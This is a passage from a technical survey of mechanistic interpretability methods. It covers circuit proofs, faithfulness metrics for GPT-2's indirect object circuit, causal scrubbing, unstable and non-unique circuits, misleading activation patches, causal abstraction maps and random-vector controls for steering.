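| Account with shuffled vectors | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantee averaged 50.4 percent because it was close to 100 percent for about half of the networks and zero for the rest. When the researchers inspected the networks with a guarantee of zero, they found that many did not fit the explanation, for instance because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The proofs exposed this mismatch, which the earlier observations had missed because all the networks had the properties that Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues described.

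A guarantee of zero does not refute the coset account, because Wu and colleagues had to turn an informal explanation into a proof themselves, and they acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. Their own account has strong support for about half of the networks, and the other half still lack a verified explanation.

Neither standard has worked on a full language model. The largest network that Palumbo and colleagues tested has two layers, and the first compact proofs covered one-layer transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. The main obstacle for proofs is that real weights differ from the ideal ones in small ways with no pattern, so a proof has to assume the largest possible error at every step. If each layer could triple the error it receives, an error of 0.1 could grow to 8.1 after four layers.

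Researchers also had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but rebuilds the activations of many layers from one list of features. For a story-writing model with 33 million weights, the method gives a meaningful bound within one feed-forward layer, but over the whole model the possible errors are so large that the proof guarantees nothing. Researchers therefore still rely on ablation and patching to study circuits in language models.

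## The indirect object circuit and how faithfulness is measured

The circuit that researchers have tested most in a real language model is in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this ability to a circuit of 26 heads. They call the task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject.

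They measured performance by the logit difference, which here is Mary's logit minus John's. A logit is the score the model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. Over 100,000 generated sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

### How the heads find the name

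In the proposed account, the model uses seven groups of heads to find the names in the sentence, discard the one that appears twice and output the other. A head "attends to" a word when it draws information from that word's position.

| Group | Where it acts | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | "went", just after the first "John" | Record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
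| Induction heads | The second "John" | Use the record at "went" to pass on the same position |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | The last word | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads (3) | The last word | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads (2) | The last word | Lower the logits of names they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads (8) | The last word | Take over if someone removes the name movers |

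Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output with a technique they call path patching. They replaced one head's output, only along chosen paths, with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and checked whether the logit difference fell. They then tested the roles separately. For instance, when they simulated a name mover attending to a single name, that name had one of the five highest logits more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

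The account leaves out the feed-forward layers, which all stayed in place during these experiments. The model could still do the task without any one of them except the first, but it failed when the researchers removed all the later ones together. The 26 heads therefore depend on computations that the account doesn't describe.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit C against the full model M, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside C with its average activation over sentences with three unrelated names. Such an average keeps what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, but not which name it is. They write F for the average logit difference and set three criteria:

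- Faithfulness: the circuit should perform like the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: the two should still perform alike after the same damage. For any set of heads K in the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small.
- Minimality: every head should matter. For each head v, there should be some set K such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's performance.

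The faithfulness gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87 percent of the model's logit difference of 3.56. But if a model contained two copies of a mechanism, either of which was enough for the task, a circuit with only one copy would still be perfectly faithful. The completeness criterion is meant to detect the missing copy. If researchers removed the copy they had found from both the circuit and the model, the circuit would fail but the model would still do the task.

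The circuit looked complete when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the worst set by adding one head at a time, the gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole logit difference. In the minimality test, removing any head changed performance by at least 1 percent of the original logit difference, given a suitable choice of K.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also describes a simpler circuit that leaves out two of the seven groups of heads, the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but it failed the completeness tests more easily. Choosing by faithfulness alone would have favoured this less complete circuit.

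### Heads that take over after an ablation

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they removed all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads had increased their contributions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured this increase for one backup head, the seventh head in layer 11. Its direct contribution rose from 0.07 in the intact model to 0.21 after the removal, while that of a randomly chosen head stayed near zero.

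Suppose a head contributes 1.0 to the logit difference, and removing it makes later heads contribute 0.8 more. The measured drop is 0.2, so the experiment understates the head's normal contribution by four fifths. *Copy Suppression* (2023) therefore compares each later head's contribution before and after the ablation to calculate its share of the total repair.

This behaviour also occurs outside the name task. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer was removed during factual recall, another compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of ordinary text and found that the model compensates, though imperfectly, for the removal of many heads in later layers. Wang and colleagues suspected that the effect comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but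 they didn't test this. Because of this compensation, a small drop in performance after an ablation is weak evidence that the removed component was unused.

### How the percentage moves

A faithfulness score also depends on what replaces the rest of the network. In this invented example, the circuit and the sentence stay the same:

| Rest of the network | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Difference | Share of the model's difference |
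|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 14 | 10 | 4 | 100% |
| Set to zero | 7 | 5 | 2 | 50% |
| Set to its average | 13.4 | 9.9 | 3.5 | 87.5% |
| Resampled from another sentence | 13 | 10 | 3 | 75% |

Replacing activations with zeros removes all their information, including the signal that a name should come next, so both names' logits fall and the circuit's heads receive inputs unlike any they normally get. Averaging and resampling both preserve that signal, but resampling also brings in details of one particular sentence, which may interfere.

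Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, reviewed seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They also varied the procedure for the published circuit and compared the scores. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, though the difference was statistically significant only when they replaced whole heads. Replacing activations at every word, instead of only at the words where a head was inactive in the circuit, also lowered the score. Replacing individual connections between heads, rather than whole heads, raised it substantially. The version closest to the original hypothesis, with separate connections and specified words, had a median score well above 100 percent, which means the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

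The faithfulness score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the model's difference is 6 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.25/3.25, or 69 percent. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 50 and 300, gives 175 percent. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which also gave the lower figure on the real data. When Miller and colleagues scored prompts individually, a few reached tens of thousands of percent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) replies that such extreme scores come from dividing by a small number and don't indicate major defects in a circuit. That explains the outliers, but scores for the middle half of the prompts also spanned up to 50 percentage points.

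Some of these choices change what is being tested. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves that information intact and makes the connection seem unnecessary, while zeroing destroys it and makes the connection seem essential. An earlier study had concluded that three automatic search methods failed to recover the correct circuit, but its "correct" circuit assumed zeroing while the methods relied on resampling. Once the two matched, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly. For GPT-2, zeroing similarly tests what makes the model produce a name at all, whereas averaging tests what makes it pick the right one.

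### Six circuits under hypothesis tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests that a circuit passes or fails. The circuit should outperform the full model on about half of the prompts and do worse on the rest. When the circuit is removed, the remaining network's performance should be unrelated to the full model's. Removing any of the circuit's connections should have a larger effect than removing one from an irrelevant path. They simulated irrelevant paths by adding random ones to the circuit.

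Two circuits built into networks by hand passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed two, and one for completing Python documentation passed one. The indirect object circuit and a circuit for predicting a year later than a given one failed all three. About 20 percent of the connections in the indirect object circuit, and about half of those in the year circuit, could be removed with little loss.

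These tests are strict. A circuit fails the first test if it falls even slightly short of the model on most prompts. The minimality test also differs from the original one, which let researchers remove a head's substitutes before checking whether the head mattered. In a less strict test, Shi and colleagues compared each circuit with 100 random ones. The indirect object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections.

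In removal experiments on both the name and the year circuits, Shi and colleagues found that replacing the entire model's activations did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This happened when the replacement activations came from altered prompts, but not when they were zeros. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit can't establish its quality without other tests.

### Causal scrubbing

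The tests so far ask which parts matter, but an explanation also claims what information the parts carry. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, describe a way to test this. It goes as follows:

1. Write down which parts of the network matter, what information each one carries and which later parts use it.
2. For each part, choose a different input on which that information is the same. For a part that supposedly doesn't matter, choose any input.
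3. Replace the part's activation with the one from the chosen input. Do this separately for every path from input to output, because a head may serve different purposes on different paths.
4. Check whether the model still performs as well. If the explanation is right, none of the swaps removed anything the model needed.

Wang and colleagues found that S-inhibition heads transmit the position of the first "John" and, with a smaller effect, which name to avoid. An ordinary faithfulness test would miss the error in a claim that they transmit only the position, because it leaves the heads inside the circuit alone. To test that claim, a researcher could replace the heads' activations with those from a sentence that repeats "Nora", with the first "Nora" in the same position. Performance should fall, whereas it would stay the same if the claim were true.

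Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* posts apply the method to a small language model that continues repeated sequences and to a network that checks whether brackets balance. The method is hard to scale up because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. If each layer had just one component, which a path could pass through or skip, 12 layers would give 2¹² = 4,096 paths, and GPT-2 small has 12 heads in every layer. Miller and colleagues left such experiments out for this reason. A vague explanation can also pass easily, because it permits few swaps and so has few chances to fail.

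### Many explanations that all pass

Several incompatible explanations of a network may pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs, A or B, is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, or by checking separately for "A but not B" and "B but not A" and then whether either holds. Both methods produce the same output from different intermediate values.

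In one of their two searches, Méloux and colleagues started from circuits. They ran each part of the network with everything else deleted and found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. For each circuit, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

Starting from algorithms, they took only two candidates and looked for groups of neurons that could represent their intermediate values. A match counted as perfect if copying activations between inputs always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

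The totals make the disagreement look somewhat larger than it is, because two circuits that differ by one spare connection count as two. The gate readings are a more serious problem because Méloux and colleagues had already excluded trivial differences, such as swapping 0 and 1. Many of the remaining readings therefore give different accounts of what the neurons compute.

XOR is also an easy test to pass because it has only four combinations of inputs, apart from added noise. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but using more than four did not clearly reduce it further. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the search from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit reading. In a larger network that distinguishes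 handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Nobody can search a language model this way. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proposes a more practical criterion. It calls a model's circuits strongly non-unique if two of them are faithful within a set tolerance but share few connections. Finding such a pair would not prove either circuit wrong. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work on Llama-2 7B in which several pathways produce the answer at the same time, so two different circuits may each describe part of what the model does.

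### Circuits that change with the data

Automatic search methods score each connection by its effect on the output, average the scores over many prompts and keep the connections that score highest. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that the result is an estimate from a sample, although researchers rarely report its uncertainty.

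For example, a connection might score 0.9 on half of the prompts and −0.7 on the rest, for an average of 0.1. If the cutoff is 0.08, the connection is included in the circuit. If the first kind of prompt makes up 48 percent of a new sample, the average falls to 0.068 and the connection is excluded, although the model hasn't changed.

They tested three tasks, including indirect object identification, on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They drew 100 new datasets at random from each original one and repeated the whole circuit search on each. They also paraphrased prompts, altered the replacement activations and changed the search settings. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits with 100 connections each, 60 of them shared, would score 60/140, or 0.43.

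The circuits were highly unstable under nearly every kind of change. Part of the variation came from the model's own behaviour, since exact scores for the same connection in GPT-2 differed widely between prompts. The fast approximations that most researchers use added error. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that swapping in equivalent examples can produce a substantially different circuit, and proposes methods with stability guarantees. *CIRCUS* (2026) repeats the search under many settings and reports how often each connection survives, which separates stable connections from those that depend on the analyst's choices.

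The form of the prompt also affects a circuit's score. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used a fast method to find circuits with 5 percent of GPT-2's connections, and scored them on a scale where 1 means the circuit matches the model. A circuit found on sentences that mention the right name first scored −0.12 on such sentences and 0.20 on sentences that mention it second. A circuit found on the second kind of sentence scored −0.25 on the first kind and 0.12 on the second. Both circuits did better on the second kind, as the hand-built circuit did in Miller and colleagues' experiments.

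### What a place on the leaderboard means

Shared benchmarks remove some of this freedom by fixing the prompts, the replacement activations and the score. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compare methods on indirect objects, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. One track ranks methods that find circuits, and another ranks methods that locate a concept within an activation. For circuits, faithfulness is

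f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. If m(∅) is −1 in the invented example above, the resampled circuit scores (3 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.8 instead of 0.75. Each method supplies circuits of many sizes, and the benchmark combines their scores in two ways. CPR is the average of f over all sizes, and higher is better. CMD is the average distance of f from 1, and lower is better.

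CPR and CMD can disagree. A method whose circuits score 1.5 at every size has a CPR of 1.5 and a CMD of 0.5, while one whose circuits match the model exactly has a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. The first method ranks higher on CPR even though its circuits exaggerate the model's preference. Real methods also produce such circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the benchmark in which the highest CPR for indirect objects in GPT-2 was 2.43. It found no clear overall winner, because the best method depended on the measure. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reports that most of another method's lead on CPR comes from overshooting 1.

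A good CMD doesn't guarantee that a method finds the right connections either. Testing each connection individually gave a nearly perfect CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. But on a network with a known circuit, the same method ranked the true connections worse than random scores did (0.28 against 0.44, where 1 is perfect). Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few examples, since the method is slow.

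The score may also rank the worse of two circuits higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared circuits of equal size and checked which one gave the model's answer more often on new prompts. They then checked whether a standard faithfulness score, based on the full set of output probabilities, ranked the same circuit higher. Among altered versions of the indirect object circuit, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 6.1 percent of pairs with resampling, 24.7 percent with averages and 19.5 percent with zeros. Among circuits from four automatic search methods, this happened in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, even with resampling.

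Some disagreement is inevitable, because a circuit can get the top answer right and the other probabilities wrong. The check on new prompts also used resampling, which favours that version of the score. Still, when Geng and colleagues restored selected signals from the intact model, 96 of 100 chosen errors reversed, so the artificial inputs at least partly caused them. By their count, the published circuit gives the same answer as the model 99 percent of the time. The original score of 87 percent measured the strength of the preference.

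*CircuitKIT* (2026) responds to such problems by scoring circuits on six measures, including whether the search finds the same circuit in new samples. Well-known circuits also make it harder to test AI agents that do interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that GPT-5 can describe the indirect object circuit when asked, so an agent might report it from memory instead of discovering it.

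### What a partial circuit can predict

One defence of circuits is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique or complete if it predicts what the model will do. Wang and colleagues predicted that if the model finds the right name by discarding the repeated one, repeating both names would lead it to the wrong name more often. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 percent, so the added length did not cause the errors. They concede that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit.

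A prediction about edits is stronger evidence, because it concerns the heads themselves. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) studied a task about the colours of objects and found that it uses largely the same heads as the indirect object task. The inhibition heads were active, but they sent a noisy signal that didn't help the later heads find the answer. When the researchers made the inhibition heads behave more as they do in the indirect object task, accuracy rose sharply and the later heads changed as expected. The roles that Wang and colleagues described therefore held up on a task they had not studied, even though their circuit was incomplete.

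An edit that affects one task as predicted can still damage others. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads, overlap heavily between tasks, and that removing one damages other tasks as much as its own. Removing circuits made of individual neurons did far more damage to their own task than to others, but few of the neurons recurred across examples of that task. Someone who edits a model's heads to change one behaviour therefore needs to test the model's other abilities.

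## An intervention that works for the wrong reason

The circuit experiments replaced whole heads or layers, but one component can carry several kinds of information at once. Researchers therefore also patch only one direction in the activations. If the output changes as predicted, they often conclude that the model uses this direction to represent the information. But a patch can produce the predicted output through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

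### Patching one direction

A direction is a vector v of length 1, and the dot product v · h measures how far an activation h extends along it. To patch the direction, researchers run the model on a base input and a source input, then shift the base activation along v until it extends as far as the source activation does:

h patched = h base + (v · h source − v · h base) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a network small enough to follow this by hand. It has one input x, three hidden units and one output y:

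a = x, b = 0, c = x

y = 2b + c

The output always equals x, which it receives only through c. Unit a also holds x but isn't connected to the output, and unit b is connected to the output but is always 0.

If the base input is 1 and the source input is −1, the hidden states (a, b, c) are (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, −1). The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 weights a and b equally. The base state's component along this direction is 1/√2 and the source state's is −1/√2, so the patch adds −√2 times the direction, or (−1, −1, 0), to the base state.

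| Direction patched | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| a alone | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| b alone | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| c alone | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Equal mix of a and b | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |

Patching the mixed direction gives the source's output, as if that direction carried x, but c still holds the base value of 1. The patch works because a differs between the two inputs and the mixed direction turns part of that difference into a change in b, which affects the output. In Makelov and colleagues' terms, a is causally disconnected and b is dormant, and patching either one alone has no effect.

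No input can produce the patched state, because b is always 0 in a normal run. Interventions used in practice can have a similar problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tested three common kinds, including edits with sparse autoencoders, and found that all three push activations away from their natural distribution, even when the behaviour changes as intended.

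### The same effect in GPT-2

A feed-forward layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers. Like unit a, at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations, or three quarters, therefore have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues looked for a misleading direction among these dimensions, using the indirect object task about Mary and John. In the published circuit, the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 signal to the name movers whether the repeated name came first or second. The feed-forward part of layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but the original study found no significant contribution from it.

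They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a direction until patching it has the desired effect on the output. They trained one direction on the layer 8 neurons and another on the residual stream just after that layer. Each patch came from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order, so a successful patch should make the model choose the wrong name.

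They then split each direction into a part that later components can detect and a part they can't. For the neurons, the layer's output weights determine the split. Every part of the residual stream is visible to at least one later component, so there they counted as detectable only what the three name movers detect. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A fall of more than 100 percent means the model now favours the wrong name on average.

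| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons: trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Neurons: detectable part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Neurons: whole layer | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream: trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: detectable part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The direction in the neurons lost most of its effect when the part of it that can't influence anything was removed. If the layer normally passed on the order of the names, patching the whole layer should also have pushed the model towards the wrong name, but it slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right one. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in both tests. It was also similar to the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention, with a cosine similarity of 0.78,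 compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

DAS can therefore find a real signal as well as a misleading one. Makelov and colleagues recommend using it on the residual stream, because every update to a token's vector passes through there and no earlier signal can bypass the patch. They expect misleading directions in most feed-forward layers that lie between two components when one passes a signal to the other. The layer's neurons receive that signal from the residual stream, so some combination of them will vary with it. The layer's output weights can push the residual stream in almost any direction, so another combination will change the answer. Both would be true even if the layer played no part in the task. When they replaced the layer's weights with random ones, they still found a direction that worked, and its effect was even stronger.

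### What an edited fact shows about where it was stored

Makelov and colleagues repeated the experiment on facts in GPT-2 XL. They could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" by patching one direction from a prompt about the Colosseum. The effect disappeared when they used only the detectable part of the direction or patched the whole layer.

This affects how we should interpret ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing the output weights W of one feed-forward layer. For an activation h, the edit adds (b · h)a to the layer's output, where a and b are fixed vectors. A patch does something very similar, adding the vector Wv in proportion to how much it changes the activation along v. Makelov and colleagues built interventions on single directions that closely matched ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35. Without the undetectable part, none of these interventions raised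 the new answer's probability by even a thousandth of the possible increase.

A successful ROME edit is not evidence that the layer already stored the fact, because the edit can work by opening a new route. This may explain an earlier finding that ROME also works in layers where the fact does not appear to be stored. Opening a new route is not a fault in ROME, since an edit is supposed to change the model.

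### Whether to call it an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which several of them had developed. They reran the name experiment and got similar results. A direction in the residual stream flipped 70 percent of answers, and one in the neurons flipped 4 percent. They disagree with Makelov et al. about what the results mean.

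They first show that the test that uses only the detectable part of a direction can reject a good direction. In the small network, y = 2b + c, so the output depends only on how far the hidden state extends along (0, 2, 1). The part of c's direction along this line is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using only that part in the patching formula moves the output from 1 to 0.6 instead of −1, which is 20 percent of the full effect, so even c would count as an illusion by this test.

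But this calculation leaves the part at its reduced length, while a patch along a direction uses a vector of length 1. When the part is rescaled to that length, the hidden state becomes (1, −0.8, 0.6) and the output −1, so c keeps its full effect. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger, but for the patch itself it makes the loss smaller. The test is still unreliable in the small network, because the misleading mix of a and b passes too. With only one output, every direction that affects it has the same detectable part. GPT-2's layer has 768 outputs, so the test can distinguish more there, but failing it is still a warning sign rather than proof.

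Wu and colleagues also argue that the misleading direction can be part of a valid description. Define s = a + b and d = b − a. The output is then

y = s + d + c = x − x + x

Patching s replaces the first x with the source's value, and the other two cancel. Under this description, s does carry x, and d normally cancels it. Makelov and colleagues accept that the algebra allows this but doubt that strong signals cancel almost exactly in so many layers. They add that a similar redescription of GPT-2 would have to mix activations from different components, such as feed-forward layers and the residual stream.

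A third objection concerns the measurements. Wu and colleagues interpret a flip rate of 4 percent as a failure to find anything, and note that the logit difference can fall by half without changing the answer. For instance, a drop in the right name's probability from 50.5 to 50.25 percent roughly halves the logit difference. But GPT-2 is rarely that close to a tie on this task. A fall of 46.7 percent from its usual logit difference cuts the odds on the right name from about 33 to 1 to between 6 and 7 to 1. That is a substantial effect for a single direction, even though the model usually still gives the right name.

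Their criticism of the experiment on facts is more damaging. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may simply force a particular answer. The experiment shows that a patch can change a fact without locating it, but not that a search trained and tested on many facts would mislead in the same way. The name experiment doesn't have this weakness, because its test sentences used new names, objects and templates.

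Both groups agree that patching the neurons' direction changes the model's preference, but this doesn't establish that the model normally uses that direction. The best evidence that it doesn't is that patching the whole layer had the opposite effect. Exact cancellation could also explain that result, but that explanation would need its own evidence.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The test uses interchange interventions, which *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines as setting a variable to the value it would have for a different input. Researchers make the same intervention in the algorithm and in the network, and check whether the outputs agree. Activation patching is an interchange intervention on a network.

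For example, a proposed algorithm for adding two-digit numbers has a variable that is 1 if the units add up to more than 9 and 0 otherwise. The variable is 1 for 27 + 64, which gives 91, and 0 for 18 + 11. If researchers copy the 0 into the first sum, the algorithm gives 81. If the proposed location of the variable in the network is right, copying the activations there from the second sum into the first should make the network answer 81 too.

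Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such input pairs for which the network and the altered algorithm give the same output.

To make the swap in the network, researchers need to know which part of an activation corresponds to the algorithm's variable. They use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the activation as a list of numbers and assigns some of them to the variable. They swap those numbers and convert the list back into an activation. DAS trains such a map, usually a rotation, so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible.

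### A map that can match anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test becomes empty if the map can be any reversible function. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task then matches every network that solves it:

- There are at most countably many possible inputs, which is true of text.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
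- Every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions let the map make up for steps that the network doesn't carry out. An activation identifies its input exactly, so a flexible enough map can extract whatever information the algorithm uses. After the swap, the map can produce an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires. A probe that memorises its training labels has a similar problem.

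The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible maps, which were small neural networks, on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The proposed algorithm for the name task checks whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses the result to choose the answer. The maps reached 100 percent accuracy at every model size, even though the Pythia models had random weights and could not do the task. On a simpler task with a small random network, the best map reached over 80 percent.

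Not every attempt succeeded. When the researchers repeated the name experiment with five other versions of the largest model, they found no match for one version. Another algorithm, for the simpler task, stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map, apparently because the map was too small. The same map could fit the training examples almost perfectly when there were only 1,000 of them.

### What a restricted map assumes

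A linear map such as a rotation has much less freedom. It can describe an activation by how far it extends along new directions, but it can't do further calculations on the result. In the 410-million-weight model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model's performance did, and came close to 100 percent only at the end of training. The most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout, including before training began. Restricting the map therefore makes the score depend much more on what the network has learned.

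Restricting the maps to linear ones also assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent information along directions. If a network represents a variable in some other way, a linear map may miss an algorithm that the network uses. In the simpler task, where the network decides whether two comparisons have the same result, linear maps did much worse on the third layer than on earlier ones, while flexible maps did well on all three. The third layer might represent the comparisons non-linearly, or the flexible map might be supplying them itself. We can't tell from accuracy alone which is true, and this is the dilemma in the paper's title.

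Philosophers faced a similar problem before neural networks became common. Geiger and colleagues recount that, under early theories, a physical system runs a computation if its states can be mapped onto the computation's states. Critics replied that this condition was too easy to satisfy, and many philosophers concluded that stricter criteria were needed. Geiger and colleagues suggest judging mappings partly by how well they generalise and predict.

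One experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this advice. In their main tests, the training and test sentences differed but could share names. When they tested only on new names, even a flexible map could no longer match the algorithm to the random network. For the trained network, the flexible map was still perfect and the linear one did reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore exposed the false match without assuming linearity, though a map that generalises could still be wrong.

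### Linear maps can be misled too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper with some of the same authors, shows that linearity isn't enough. It describes a language model with an extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can link the neuron to this direction, so that swapping a man for a woman changes "is" to "are". The test would then wrongly suggest that the model makes verbs agree with the subject's gender.

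They found a map that had this effect in Pythia-1B without adding a neuron, using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of only two dimensions. They also proved that such false matches can exist for any pair of directions in which one clearly separates the inputs and the other controls the output, provided the pair meets certain conditions. Under stricter conditions, a rotation alone can produce a false match.

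The gender example is harmless because nobody would believe it, but the same method produced a plausible result. Llama 3.1 8B solves more than 99 percent of two-digit additions, and earlier work using rotations had failed to find the carrying variable in it. The slightly more flexible map seemed to find it in two dimensions. But when Sutter and colleagues removed those dimensions, the model still got 98.8 percent of sums right, compared with 99.1 percent before. Removing random pairs of dimensions left an average of 99.12 percent, give or take 0.13.

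The model therefore hardly needs these dimensions for addition, although the small drop means it may use them a little, and other components may have compensated for their loss. The arrangement of the activations supports the same conclusion, because the direction that separated sums with carrying from sums without it was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For real subject-verb agreement, the two directions could line up. The carrying signal could also shift answers by amounts other than 10, as if the map had connected it to an unrelated mechanism.

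These cases are harder to detect than the dormant unit in the small network. The direction that changes the output may be active for other inputs, so the patched activation can look normal. The direction that separates the inputs may also matter for other tasks, so it may still be connected to the output.

### Random vectors as a control for steering

Steering is an intervention that adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for instance to make its writing angrier. Like other edits, it needs a matched control. A simple one is to add a random vector of the same length and compare the results. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), a random vector as long as the anger vector had no visible effect on GPT-2 XL's writing, but a random vector at ten times that strength noticeably changed the outputs.

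*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) measured how much this matters. It used a probe to find a direction for a category it calls "social", then steered the language model OLMo towards and away from it. At the highest strength, steering with a random direction lowered the rate of social outputs by 7.8 percentage points. Compared with that random direction, adding the probe's direction raised the rate by 33.9 points and subtracting it lowered the rate by 24.9. Most of the effect therefore depended on which direction was used, but a comparison with no steering would have overstated the reduction by nearly 8 points.

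The study used only one random direction and acknowledges that others might behave differently. Testing several would give a better idea of the normal range of effects. Effects also vary between models. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector, found little or no effect from random planes in five of six models.

Comparing a trained direction with a random vector won't reveal whether the direction works through a dormant route, one the model doesn't normally use. A direction trained to change the output will usually change it more than a random one in either case. A better control is to run the same search where the mechanism can't exist, such as in a network with random weights.

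## The model's own account of its reasoning

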